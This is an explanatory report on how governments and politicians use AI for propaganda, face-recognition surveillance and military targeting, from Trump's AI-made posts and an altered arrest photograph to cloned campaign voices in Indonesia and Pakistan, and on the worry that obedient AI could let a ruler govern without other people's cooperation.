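# How political leaders and governments use AI for propaganda, surveillance and war, and what it suggests about superintelligence in a ruler's hands

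## What counts as documented, and what the worry is

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to make propaganda, watch people and choose targets in war. These uses spread in the 2020s, as software for writing text, making pictures, recognising faces and sifting military intelligence became cheap enough for everyday work. Both democracies and dictatorships have adopted them. The best-known cases include AI-made videos on the US president's social media account, face-recognition cameras in the Moscow underground and the Israeli military's targeting software in Gaza.

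This report often refers to heads of state, who are the formal chiefs of their countries, and heads of government, who run the executive. In the United States, the president is both. Israel and India split the jobs, and there the prime minister's orders are what matter.

Russian president Vladimir Putin made an early and much-quoted statement about AI and power on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year. At a national "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl Region, he told pupils that AI brings huge opportunities and threats that are hard to predict, and that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). *For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race* (Simonite, 2017)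 reported that the live video also went to 16,000 selected schools.

Some outlets took this as a plan for Russian conquest. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, pointed out that Putin also called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how as it shares nuclear technology. Putin was talking about rivalry between countries, so his 2017 remark is poor evidence about a ruler's hold over his own people.

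### The worry

Rulers have always needed other people. A president who wants to jail an opponent needs police to make the arrest, an official to draw up the papers and guards to run the prison, and any of them can refuse, stall or call a journalist. If enough of them refuse at once, the ruler falls. AI might do some of that work, and software that reliably carries out its owner's orders won't refuse out of conscience or to protect relatives. The extreme worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. If such a system were also aligned, meaning that it reliably does what the people in control of it intend, whether or not their aims are good, one person might be able to govern without anybody else's cooperation.

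None of this depends on how the ruler came to power. An elected leader commands the same army and police as a dictator would, and legal limits on that command only work if officials refuse illegal orders. South Korea faced this test in December 2024, when its elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared emergency martial law. Yoon ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament and tried to track the whereabouts of judges and politicians (Won 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). Martial law ended after six hours at the National Assembly's request, and the Constitutional Court unanimously upheld Yoon's impeachment the following April.

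Won's account doesn't involve AI, but the case matters because of how many people Yoon needed. Newsday reported that hours before the declaration, Yoon called the national police chief, Cho Ji Ho, and the Seoul police chief to a safe house, where they went over the plan with the defence minister. The Constitutional Court later removed Cho as well, ruling that he had carried out orders he clearly knew to be unlawful. Under Korean law, then, a police chief has a duty to refuse such orders. A president with enough obedient machines would not have needed the safe-house meeting, and the cameras and software to track judges already exist.

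### The technologies

A language model is an AI system that its makers train to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and then reward for following instructions. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its rival Anthropic, are the best known. Language models write, translate, summarise and plan on request, so a government can use one for clerical work in almost any language. That work may be as ordinary as drafting a pension letter, but it can equally serve a covert influence operation, an organised attempt to sway opinion that hides who is behind it. For example, a small office can produce comments for a foreign audience whose language nobody in the office speaks.

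Putin has since made language models central to his case for AI. In a speech, he said they can influence the views of entire nations and called dependence on foreign models unacceptable (Bryanski, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). In April 2026 he told a government meeting that Russia needs its own models to guarantee its security and defence (TASS, *Russia needs to develop its own LLMs to guarantee its progress*).

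A company has more control over how its model is used when it runs the model itself. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers, so it can read requests, train the model to refuse some of them and ban the people who make them. Anybody can download the files of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the maker can't watch or stop the use. Several of the strongest open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, are Chinese.

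Image and video generators turn a written description, often combined with a photograph, into a picture or a clip. Related software copies a voice from a recording. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording made with these tools that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Many government AI images are not deepfakes, because they are cartoons that no viewer would take for a photograph. Politicians use them to mock or flatter, and they cost very little to make. Because good fakes exist, a public figure caught on a genuine recording can call it fake and hope that people believe him. This advantage is known as the liar's dividend.

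Face recognition software uses a neural network to convert each face into a list of numbers, called a template, so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. It then compares two templates and computes a similarity score. According to NIST, the American standards agency that tests such software, most systems identify a stranger by comparing the new face with every face in a database, sorting the scores and returning the faces that score above a threshold. The system's owner chooses the threshold. Lowering it finds more people whose photographs are old or blurred, but also puts more innocent people on the list the police receive.

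False matches also tend to increase with the size of the database. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a search through ten million photographs will turn up about ten strangers on average. (NIST notes that a significant minority of algorithms do not search one comparison at a time, and for those this simple multiplication fails.) A government can use the software to put a name to a face in a crowd and, with enough cameras, to find that person again next week, though some of the names will be wrong.

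A military decision-support system is software that sorts data and proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), published by a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguishes three functions. The software can describe a situation, for instance by flagging relevant intelligence; predict events, such as where enemy troops will move; and recommend an action. With it, a few analysts can quickly work through material that would once have occupied a large staff.

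A fully autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets with no human decision in between. It need not contain any AI, since some definitions include landmines. If it misidentifies a target, the mistake can kill immediately, whereas a decision-support system's mistake kills only if somebody acts on it. On paper, that is a real safeguard. But people tend to trust a machine's output (automation bias), and Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a "passive approver" of whatever the system recommends. The International Committee of the Red Cross raises the same concern about over-reliance in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. This matters for the worry about rulers because an officer who could refuse to approve an attack may never consider refusing when he has a long list of targets and a few seconds for each.

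### Four grades of evidence

Claims about governments and AI come from sources of very different quality, so this report labels them as coming from an official record, a court or official inquiry, a company disclosure, or a press report based on leaks or unnamed sources. These labels do not establish whether a claim is true.

**Official record** covers a government's own posts, contracts and statements. For example, Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) reports that Putin created a national AI commission by decree in February 2026 and appointed to it the defence minister and the director of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The decree proves what Putin ordered, but it isn't evidence that the FSB uses any particular system. Governments also boast and conceal, so a contract is usually better evidence than a speech, because somebody had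 to pay for it.

**Court or official inquiry** covers findings by people with the power to question the parties. In 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a protest banner and a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist, and police arrested him there several days later. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Use of facial-recognition technology breached rights of Moscow underground protestor* (2023), the judges accepted that police had used face recognition to identify and locate him. The police had not admitted this, and Russian law does not require them to record their use of the technology. The judges reasoned that nothing else explained how police had identified him so fast, that the Russian government had neither explicitly denied using it nor offered another account, and that similar cases were publicly known. Their reasoning is sound, but it shows that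 even a finding of this grade can rest on inference.

**Company disclosure** means that an AI company describes misuse of its product from data that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents. Readers have to rely on both OpenAI's account of what the user typed and the user's account of what happened. For instance, the user claimed that operators had filed thousands of complaints to get one dissident's X account restricted. OpenAI could see that X had restricted the account, but could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints. A company also cannot see misuse of its competitors' products or of open-weight models on private machines, so the published cases over-represent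 people who used an American service and got caught.

**Press report** covers journalism based on leaks or unnamed sources. On 5 February 2026, a video depicting Barack and Michelle Obama as apes appeared on the Truth Social account of the US president, Donald Trump. Talcott (2026), in *Anger in White House over now-deleted Obamas post*, cited one person with direct knowledge who said that Trump "had not seen the video before it got posted". The reader cannot tell who this person is or who benefits from the story. But leaks are often the only way to learn about military and intelligence work. Much of what the public knows about Israel's targeting software began as leaks to journalists, and researchers word their claims to reflect this. Blanchard and Bruun write of "reported uses" in Gaza, and Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, list the Israeli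 systems under "developments and reported cases".

### Was it AI, was it the state, and did the leader know?

News coverage often runs together three separate questions: whether anyone used AI, whether the state used it, and whether the leader ordered the use or knew of it. Evidence that settles one may not settle the others. In Glukhin's case, the police were part of the state, but the use of AI was an inference, and the judges made no finding that Putin had heard of the man. OpenAI had the banned ChatGPT user's activity in its own logs, but the link to the Chinese state rests on the company's judgement that the user was "associated with" law enforcement. Nothing OpenAI published shows that China's leader ordered the use or knew of it. Such evidence is usually missing in police and military matters. A leader may have ordered or paid for a whole system without knowing of any arrest or strike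 that came out of it. He can fairly be held responsible for the system on that basis, but that doesn't show he picked the target.

The Obama video shows that it can be hard to tell whether AI was used even when the material is public. Barrow and Boak (2026), in *Trump's racist post about Obamas is deleted after bipartisan backlash*, describe a 62-second clip, nearly all of it about supposed tampering with voting machines in 2020, with a brief scene near the end of two primates with the Obamas' faces. They note that Trump's and the White House's accounts frequently repost AI-generated videos, but their description of this scene would fit either an AI generator or older editing software.

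The question of whether the post was an act of state is easier to answer. Trump has used the same account to impose import taxes and threaten military action, so it would be odd to treat the account as merely personal.

The accounts of Trump's own part kept changing. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, first defended the post as a meme and dismissed the "fake outrage". By noon the next day the post was gone and the White House was blaming a staffer. Stoddart, Demissie and colleagues (2026) reported in *Trump hasn't disciplined or fired staffer he says posted video* that Trump said that evening he had not watched the whole video before giving it to "the people" to put up. Talcott's unnamed source said Trump "had not seen the video", which fits his account only if it means he had not seen all of it. By his own account Trump passed the video on, but nobody outside the White House can tell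 whether he knew about the last two seconds. Barrow and Boak asked the White House how it vets posts and when the public can know that Trump himself is posting, but got no immediate answer.

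## AI-made images and video from Donald Trump and the White House

Trump's Truth Social account has posted so many AI-made pictures and videos that three newsrooms have tried to count them. Most show Trump as a hero or his opponents as fools, and few would deceive anyone. But in January 2026, the White House published an altered photograph of a real arrest, with the prisoner's face changed. The posts are official record, so nobody disputes that they exist, but who makes them and who decides to post them are much harder to establish.

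### Counting the posts

In *How Trump Is Using Fake Imagery to Attack Enemies and Rouse Supporters* (2025), The New York Times found that Trump had posted AI-generated images or videos at least 62 times between late 2022 and October 2025. The reporters used detection software and then checked the posts by eye. They excluded posts they could not clearly identify as AI and those that were mainly real video edited with an AI filter. At least 21 posts reimagined Trump, for instance as a king or a Nobel laureate. At least 19 supported his 2024 campaign, and at least 14 attacked opponents.

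*The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025), an analysis for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 36 AI posts from Trump between his inauguration in January 2025 and 23 October. Of these, 21 flattered Trump or his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and three promoted a position on an issue. One of the three responded to criticism of Trump for accepting a luxury jet from Qatar. It showed the Statue of Liberty wearing a sign that read "gift from a foreign nation". The White House's X account made at least 14 more AI posts over the same period.

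In the latest of the three counts, the Financial Times found at least 75 AI posts among the more than 2,700 that Trump's account published in 2026 up to late May (republished in The Irish Times, 2026). The account published 57 of the AI posts in the first three weeks of May, compared with eight in all of April. The Financial Times called its method conservative and thought the true number was probably higher.

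Adding the three counts (62, 36 and 75) would not give a reliable total, because the first two both cover January to October 2025 and must include many of the same posts. None of the three covers the last weeks of 2025. The newsrooms also had to decide how to treat doubtful pictures, and a count limited to clear cases will miss more fakes as generators improve, since the best fakes can't be clearly identified. The safest comparison is therefore between months within a single count, and in one count the number rose sevenfold from April to May 2026.

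No later full count seems to exist. James (2026), in *Trump Questions Becoming President in AI Video*, still used the May figure of 75 when summarising Trump's habits for Newsweek in December. Some outlets have since counted single bursts. Raw Story's *Trump's 'insane' AI image posting spree alarms onlookers* (2026) counted more than 40 AI pictures over several hours on 26 July, and the German site News.de, in *Donald Trump: 61 KI-Bilder in kürzester Zeit*, reported 61 in a short time in September. Forster (2026), in *Trump, 80, Slips Into AI Fantasy in 37-Post Spree*, described another burst on 6 September. Outlets picked out these days because they were his busiest, so the counts can't be scaled up to a yearly rate. Even so, the July burst alone exceeded PolitiFact's total for nine months.

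### The altered arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and former president of the Minneapolis NAACP. She had helped lead a protest during a Sunday service at a Minnesota church where a pastor is apparently also an officer of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. The government said it would charge her under a law against conspiring to violate other people's rights.

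That morning Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph on X of the arrest, showing Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression. About 30 minutes later the White House account posted what looked like the same photograph, except that Levy Armstrong was sobbing. The caption called her "a far-left agitator". Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*.

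The picture carried no watermark or other sign of editing. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* called it highly realistic and noted that the change was apparent only beside the earlier version, which Noem had posted. If her department had not released the original, Levy Armstrong could still have denied crying, but her denial would have contradicted a photograph from the government that had arrested her.

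When CBS News asked whether the White House had altered the picture, the press office replied with a link to a post by Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, who had written: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." A spokesperson told NOTUS that the account often posts memes to get its message across. In the same email, the spokesperson said that photographs of detained immigrants, which Trump had shown to reporters that week, "were not digitally altered", so the White House apparently still wanted people to accept some of its pictures as evidence.

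The White House probably used AI to edit the picture, but this is not certain. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that the method of editing was unclear but that someone had probably used AI. A skilled retoucher could have done the same work with older software, though perhaps not in half an hour. The government was clearly involved, since an official account posted the picture and an official defended it. Neither outlet reported any evidence that Trump ordered the picture or saw it beforehand.

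Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, said the "fictitious picture" would prejudice potential jurors. This seems a fair complaint, since the government prosecuting her had published a false image of how she behaved when its agents took her away. Federal law offered her little help. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in 2025, covers faked intimate images, but NOTUS reported that no federal law regulates altered images of people in general.

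### Open fantasy and realistic fakes

On 18 October 2025, after nationwide "No Kings" protests against his administration, Trump posted a video that shows him wearing a crown in the cockpit of a "King Trump" fighter jet and dropping excrement on demonstrators in American cities. The video is crude and contemptuous, but viewers can easily tell that the scene isn't real. The photograph of Levy Armstrong, by contrast, made a small, believable change to a real event and gave viewers no hint that it had been altered.

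Other posts are harder to classify. In July 2025 Trump shared an AI video of officers dragging away and handcuffing Barack Obama. It was obviously fake to most viewers, but The New York Times found Truth Social users asking whether it was real. In September he shared a fake television news report about "medbeds", nonexistent beds said to cure all diseases, and then deleted it. His press secretary said that he "saw the video and posted it" but did not explain why, and Trump may have believed the report was real.

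According to Tuquero, Trump's most shared AI post between his inauguration and October 2025 combined both kinds. The video plainly caricatured Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, by giving him a sombrero and a handlebar moustache. But it also used a cloned voice to make Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, say "Nobody likes Democrats." Users reshared the post 19,400 times.

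Trump was still posting material of both kinds in late 2026. In early November, he suggested that Dana White, the head of the UFC fighting league, might become his press secretary, then shared a cartoon of White running a press briefing. *Trump shares animated AI video saying "Michelle Obama is a man"* (Gibbs, 2026) describes fighters in the cartoon pinning one reporter to the floor for asking whether Trump threatens democracy and carrying off another who says she doesn't feel safe. The cartoon also repeats the false claim in the article's title. Trump later said he had been joking about making White press secretary.

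*Trump, 80, Self-Soothes With Unhinged 6:30AM Video* (Neal, 2026) reported on 23 November that the president had shared a clip praising him, with a voiceover that sounded like Rachel Maddow, a television host and persistent critic of his. Two days later, *Maddow Reveals Embarrassing Truth About Trump's Video of Her* (Kimmins, 2026) reported that Maddow had called it "fake AI slop". The clip was closer to the arrest photograph than to the jet, because a cloned voice reading ordinary narration gives casual listeners no obvious sign that it is fake, though the praise might have struck regular viewers as odd.

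The video of 3 December was open satire. Its title is "It's a Wonderful America", and it follows the plot of the 1946 film *It's a Wonderful Life*. An artificial Trump wonders whether he should ever have taken the job, and an artificial Ronald Reagan shows him a country called "Democratville", where Joe Biden is still president. The account that made it, The United Spot, describes its videos as parody. Trump reposted it that evening and added "Wow!" James cautioned that the repost doesn't show that Trump has such doubts about his presidency. The White House makes fantasies of this sort too. Its official website hosts a video in which Trump appears as a superhero modelled on Green Lantern, under the title *Let those who worship evil's might beware my power... Green Lantern's light!*

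### Who makes them and who posts them

Outsiders made many of the posts whose origin is known. No one has shown that the White House commissioned the December video, and an X user, @DrClownPhD, made the press-briefing cartoon. The Maddow clip came from Vietnam, according to *Rachel Maddow Has Blunt Response After Trump Shares 'AI Slop' Video* (2026), but its publisher, Comic Sands, is an entertainment site and a weak source for such a claim. The New York Times traced a video of Trump's cabinet as grim reapers to the Dilley 3000 Meme Team, a group of loyal volunteers led by the podcaster Brenden Dilley. An image of Trump receiving the Nobel Peace Prize came from the Israeli government. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's account posted it on 9 October 2025, and Trump shared it three days later, so a foreign leader can apparently get an image onto the president's feed by flattering him.

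The maker of most posts is unknown, and it is unclear how many Trump posts himself. According to The Irish Times, White House communications have shown his executive assistant, Natalie Harp, helping to write a post. The Wall Street Journal reported that she often brings him printed drafts, some taken from other accounts. On 9 May 2026, Trump's account posted a picture of him watching burning warships through binoculars and, nine seconds later, a caricature of the governor of Illinois surrounded by fast food. More followed over the next 16 minutes. Somebody must have had the pictures ready, but that could have been Trump, Harp or anyone else with access to the account.

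This uncertainty is convenient for Trump. In May 2025, less than two weeks after Pope Francis died, his account and the White House's posted an AI image of Trump in papal robes. When asked about it, Trump said somebody else had made it and he had nothing to do with it. Yet his staff present his account as his own voice.

The posts are only modestly relevant to the worry about rulers who don't need other people. A leader who wanted heroic pictures of himself every day used to need painters, photographers or a film studio, and an artist could refuse. Now one assistant and a few unpaid enthusiasts can make more pictures than he could post. But nobody involved here was reluctant, and some of Trump's millions of supporters would have drawn him as a superhero by hand. The arrest photograph is more relevant, because whoever altered it did not need the arresting officers to lie about what they had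 seen.

### The defence and the objections

The White House and its allies mostly defend the posts as jokes. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said of the jet video that Trump "is using satire to make a point." The White House wrote on X that nothing in the Constitution says "we can't post banger memes." The Nightly's *Donald Trump floods Truth Social with AI images targeting Iran* reported in July 2026 that supporters say Trump exaggerates on purpose to provoke his critics and dominate online conversation.

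The other defence, which the White House gave in a statement to the Financial Times, is that Trump "communicates directly and authentically with the American people" on Truth Social. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that strangers supply some of the material and staff may partly run the feed. It also conflicts with Trump's own reply that he had nothing to do with the papal picture.

Satire is a reasonable defence of the jet video, since democracies protect rude jokes about politicians and a president may make them too. It fails for the arrest photograph, because satire depends on the audience recognising it. David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell University, said in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026) that calling the picture a meme looked like an attempt to pass it off as another of the earlier cartoons. Zach Henry, a Republican communications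 consultant who generally praises the White House's social media team, argued in the same article that people who spend much of their time online would recognise it at once. He allowed that "your grandparents" might not, and said they would ask their children or grandchildren about it because it looks real. His defence therefore implies that the picture would mislead part of the audience unless someone corrected them.

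Critics also object that a joke can carry a serious message which the president can then disown. Katherine Ognyanova, who studies communication at Rutgers University, told Tuquero that the videos attract attention and that, if anyone asks, Trump can call them parody. Some of the July 2026 pictures promoted "Trump 2028", although the Constitution bars him from winning a third term. Such a picture lets him test the idea without proposing it. Another critic, Henk van Ess, an expert in online research methods, told the Financial Times that the feed uses two techniques common in authoritarian state media, glorifying the leader and constructing an enemy. The comparison fits the content, but an authoritarian government also controls the competing media, whereas Trump's critics could mock the jet video on television the same day.

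The second objection is that viewers may be affected by a fake even when they know it is one. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they showed, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. If that holds outside the laboratory, labelling the arrest photograph would have only partly helped Levy Armstrong. Farid raised a different concern, that official fakes make it harder for the public to trust anything else the White House publishes.

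### Blaming AI for real footage

Fakes can also make it easier for a politician to dismiss genuine evidence. On 1 September 2025 someone posted a video that appeared to show a person throwing a bag out of a White House window. A White House official told Time magazine that it showed a contractor doing routine maintenance. When a reporter asked Trump about it the next day, he said it was AI. Tuquero reports that he then said, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI." Moments later he said he might have to do so himself.

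Trump had described the liar's dividend quite accurately. According to the Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, the law professors who coined the term, reasoned that the dividend grows as the public learns how realistic deepfakes have become.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a problem in probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a voter thinks one in ten recordings of politicians is fake, and that her social media platform uses a detector which catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. Out of 1,000 recordings, she would expect 20 fakes and 855 genuine ones to get past the detector. A recording that passes would then have about a 2% chance of being fake, so a politician gains little by denying it. If she instead thinks half of all such recordings are fake,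 she would expect 100 fakes and 475 genuine ones to get past the same detector, and the chance rises about eightfold, to 17%.

Cameras can attach digital signatures that forgers can't copy, but these would only partly help. If 80% of genuine recordings carried one, nobody could plausibly deny those. But in the second example, only 95 unsigned genuine recordings would pass the detector, alongside the same 100 fakes, so an unsigned recording that passed would be slightly more likely to be fake than real. An official who secretly recorded an illegal order on an old phone could therefore struggle to convince people that the recording was genuine.

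On this reasoning, Trump's AI posts could help him even if they deceive nobody, because each one adds to the impression that fakes are everywhere. But this is deduced from a model, and whether blaming AI works on real voters has to be tested in experiments.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments on 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The researchers chose politicians who were out of office so that the study would not sway an election. Some participants in two of the experiments watched a video of the remarks, and everyone else read about them.

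In four of the experiments, participants then saw, at random, either no response from the politician or an invented statement that the story was false. The statement either stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days or blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

Against written reports, both false denials raised support for the politician, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average, a moderate effect for this kind of research. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed.

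The denials mostly failed against video. Stressing uncertainty had no significant effect in either experiment. Blaming opponents had no significant effect in February 2021, but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues could not say why the results differed. The later experiment took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%.

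These results support the worry about AI less than the headline finding suggests. Participants who read about a scandal saw the politician deny a story, which politicians have always done. Only those who watched a video saw him call it a deepfake, and he usually gained nothing by doing so. The remaining experiment compared an allegation of misinformation with an apology and a plain denial. The allegation worked better than the apology, but its advantage over the plain denial was too small to rule out chance. In another experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated his gain.

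The data also end in November 2022, before anyone with a phone could make a convincing video from a sentence of text, and people may now find it easier to believe that a video is fake. In a more recent study, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed participants video evidence of a possible political scandal, followed by either a false claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. Those who saw the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability higher than those who saw the apology. This doesn't contradict the earlier null results. An apology, unlike silence, admits guilt, so a false deepfake claim might help a politician more than apologising would, but no more than saying nothing.

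Outside the laboratory, a politician's reputation affects how people receive a claim that footage is AI-generated. In July 2023 Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, made this claim about footage of him and a colleague, arguing that anyone could obtain samples of their voices. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared the public replies to his post with those to a real deepfake and found that people trusted Ardol's post less. Many judged his claim by his bad reputation, and one told him that if he says something, he should be able to stand by it.

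## Cloned voices and avatars in campaigns in Indonesia, Pakistan and India

Parties in Indonesia, Pakistan and India used AI in their 2024 election campaigns, before most of Trump's AI posts appeared. In Indonesia, an AI-drawn cartoon made a former general look cuddly. In Pakistan, a cloned voice let a jailed politician address his supporters, and in India, software translated the prime minister's speeches. Parties also made videos in which dead leaders asked for votes.

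Labelling a video as artificial warns viewers, but it doesn't show that the person in it agreed to the words. In 2020 Manoj Tiwari, a politician from India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), approved deepfakes of himself campaigning in English and Haryanvi, which he does not speak. Experts objected that the party had not told viewers about the AI, according to Al Jazeera's *How AI is resurrecting dead Indian politicians as election looms* (2024). When a video shows a dead leader, the party can label it but can't ask for the leader's consent.

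### A cuddly general and a dead dictator

Prabowo Subianto, then Indonesia's defence minister, was 72 when he stood for president in February 2024. The army had dismissed him in the late 1990s amid allegations of human rights abuses, which he has always denied. He had run twice before as a fiery nationalist and lost. This time his campaign presented him as *gemoy*, slang for cute and cuddly. Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024) described a doe-eyed cartoon Prabowo on billboards, stickers and sweatshirts, making finger hearts and cradling his cat, Bobby.

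Commissioned artists made such pictures with Midjourney, an American image generator whose guidelines barred political campaigning. One of them, Lusi Yulistia, acknowledged that the software restricted political content but said she only used it to restyle an original photograph. Neither Midjourney nor the campaign answered Reuters' questions. The campaign also had an online platform for 15,000 volunteers. Its coordinator said the platform used technology from OpenAI, which also bans use in political campaigns. OpenAI said an initial review had found "no evidence" of its tools being used in the election.

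Prabowo clearly consented to the cartoon, since he appeared alongside it. Mietzner (2024) describes a stadium rally in Jakarta where the screen alternated between the real Prabowo, sweating, and his smiling avatar. The avatar was so obviously a cartoon that a label would have added little. Still, Chen reported in *AI 'resurrects' long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering* that his team admitted using AI only after public criticism. One of the campaign's television advertisements was more deceptive. Indonesian rules ban children from political campaigns, so the party used AI-generated children, and its spokesperson acknowledged that some viewers might have thought they were real.

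Posts tagged #Prabowo had some 19 billion views on TikTok. That is about 93 views for each of Indonesia's 205 million voters, so the total must include many repeat views. It also covers all posts with the tag, even those without the cartoon.

On 6 January 2024 Erwin Aksa, deputy chairman of Golkar, a large party that backed Prabowo, posted an AI-generated video in which the former president Suharto asked Indonesians to vote for Golkar's candidates. Suharto ruled for 32 years, died in 2008 and was once Prabowo's father-in-law. Historians estimate that between 200,000 and 800,000 people died in the anti-communist purge of 1965 and 1966, during his rise to power, according to BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*. A Golkar official told Reuters that the makers created Suharto's image with the generators Midjourney and Leonardo AI, and his voice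 with in-house technology and software from ElevenLabs, an American voice-cloning company. The party labelled the video as AI-generated, and it drew more than 4.7 million views on X.

The label did not address the most serious objection to the video. Anton Pratama, a retired officer who grew up under Suharto, told Chen he feared that Suharto's ideology was becoming popular again, not that people would believe the dictator was alive. The video appealed to viewers' affection for Suharto, which they could feel while knowing he was dead.

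Indonesia had no binding rules on AI during that campaign. In January 2025 the Constitutional Court created a narrow one, in a case brought by Gugum Ridho Putra, a lawyer who had publicly criticised the Suharto video. Candidates' campaign pictures must now be original, recent and not "excessively" manipulated with AI. The court's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025) gives no test for what is excessive, so it is unclear whether the rule would ban a cartoon. Putra had also asked the judges to restrict altered voices, or at least require labels, but they left that to lawmakers. Golkar could therefore probably publish the Suharto video again, since Suharto was not a candidate.

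As president, Prabowo has become a target of the same technology. According to the news agency ANTARA, he warned his cabinet about fake videos of him singing well and giving speeches in Mandarin and Arabic, none of which he can do. Fraudsters have also used deepfakes of him to swindle people, according to an AFP report in the AI Incident Database. In 2026 police in Cimahi arrested a man over a provocative AI video of the president. The source for the arrest is weak, because OECD's *AI-Generated Manipulated Video of President Prabowo Leads to Arrest in Cimahi* (2026) is an AI-written summary.

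Indonesia's government was still drafting its AI roadmap and ethics rules in July 2026, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026). In October, the head of its communications agency said he would combine AI with communication strategy to help the public understand the thinking behind policy, according to Metro TV's *Kepala Bakom RI Kombinasikan Strategi Komunikasi dan AI* (2026). Both this plan and the state's arrest of a critic who had used AI came before the rules were finished.

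### Imran Khan's voice from prison

ElevenLabs' software also generated the voice of Imran Khan, a jailed opposition leader in Pakistan. Khan lost office as prime minister in 2022 and was jailed in August 2023 on charges that he said were meant to keep him out of the February 2024 election. Officials prevented candidates from his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), from campaigning and censored news coverage of them, according to The New York Times' *Imran Khan's 'Victory Speech' From Jail Shows A.I.'s Peril and Promise* (2024). PTI moved its rallies online.

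Khan's first AI speech closed a five-hour live stream in December 2023. Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023) gives the party's account of how it was made. Khan sent out a shorthand script through his lawyers, and the party had it expanded into his usual rhetorical style. ElevenLabs' software then read the text in a clone of his voice. The party laid the four-minute recording over old footage and still pictures of Khan, with a caption at intervals describing it as the "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes".

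That caption accurately described the voice but was vague about the source of the words. Foreign Policy's *Pakistan's jailed Imran Khan uses AI-crafted speech to lure votes* reports that, according to party officials, Khan approved a written version from prison. If he approved the full text, the speech was as much his as any drafted by a politician's aide, but if he approved only the notes, other people chose what he appeared to say. Outsiders have only the party's word for what he approved, and a prisoner cannot easily correct a speech that misrepresents him.

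More than 4.5 million people viewed the rally across Facebook, X and YouTube, according to Dawn. Some viewers were unimpressed, including Syed Muhammad Ashar, a business manager in Lahore, who found the voice unconvincing and the grammar strange, and said nothing could replace a real rally. The internet monitoring group NetBlocks reported that social media was restricted for seven hours that night, a pattern consistent with earlier censorship of Khan's party. Pakistan's telecoms regulator said it was investigating but that access appeared normal overall.

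After the vote, Khan's cloned voice declared victory in a one-minute video that again carried a disclaimer. Candidates aligned with PTI had won the most seats, although Khan could not stand. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told The New York Times that people might support this use of AI, but that it still undermined their belief in what they see and hear.

Khan's speeches complicate the worry that AI mainly strengthens rulers. Jailing him only partly silenced him, because he needed just a lawyer to carry his notes and a few people with a computer. But the authorities still controlled the prison, and the election result did not bring his party to power at once, since his two main rivals announced plans for a coalition without it (Fortune, 2024).

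### Modi in translation

Narendra Modi used AI for a more ordinary purpose, translation. His party, the BJP, has struggled in several southern states where few people speak Hindi at home. In December 2023, at a cultural festival in Varanasi, he asked visitors from the southern state of Tamil Nadu to put on earphones and told them he was using AI for the first time. Software translated the opening part of his Hindi speech into Tamil as he spoke, according to The South First's *PM Modi's speech at Kashi Tamil Sangamam translated real time using AI* (2023). The government's Press Information Bureau identifies the software as Bhashini, a translation platform that the state developed.

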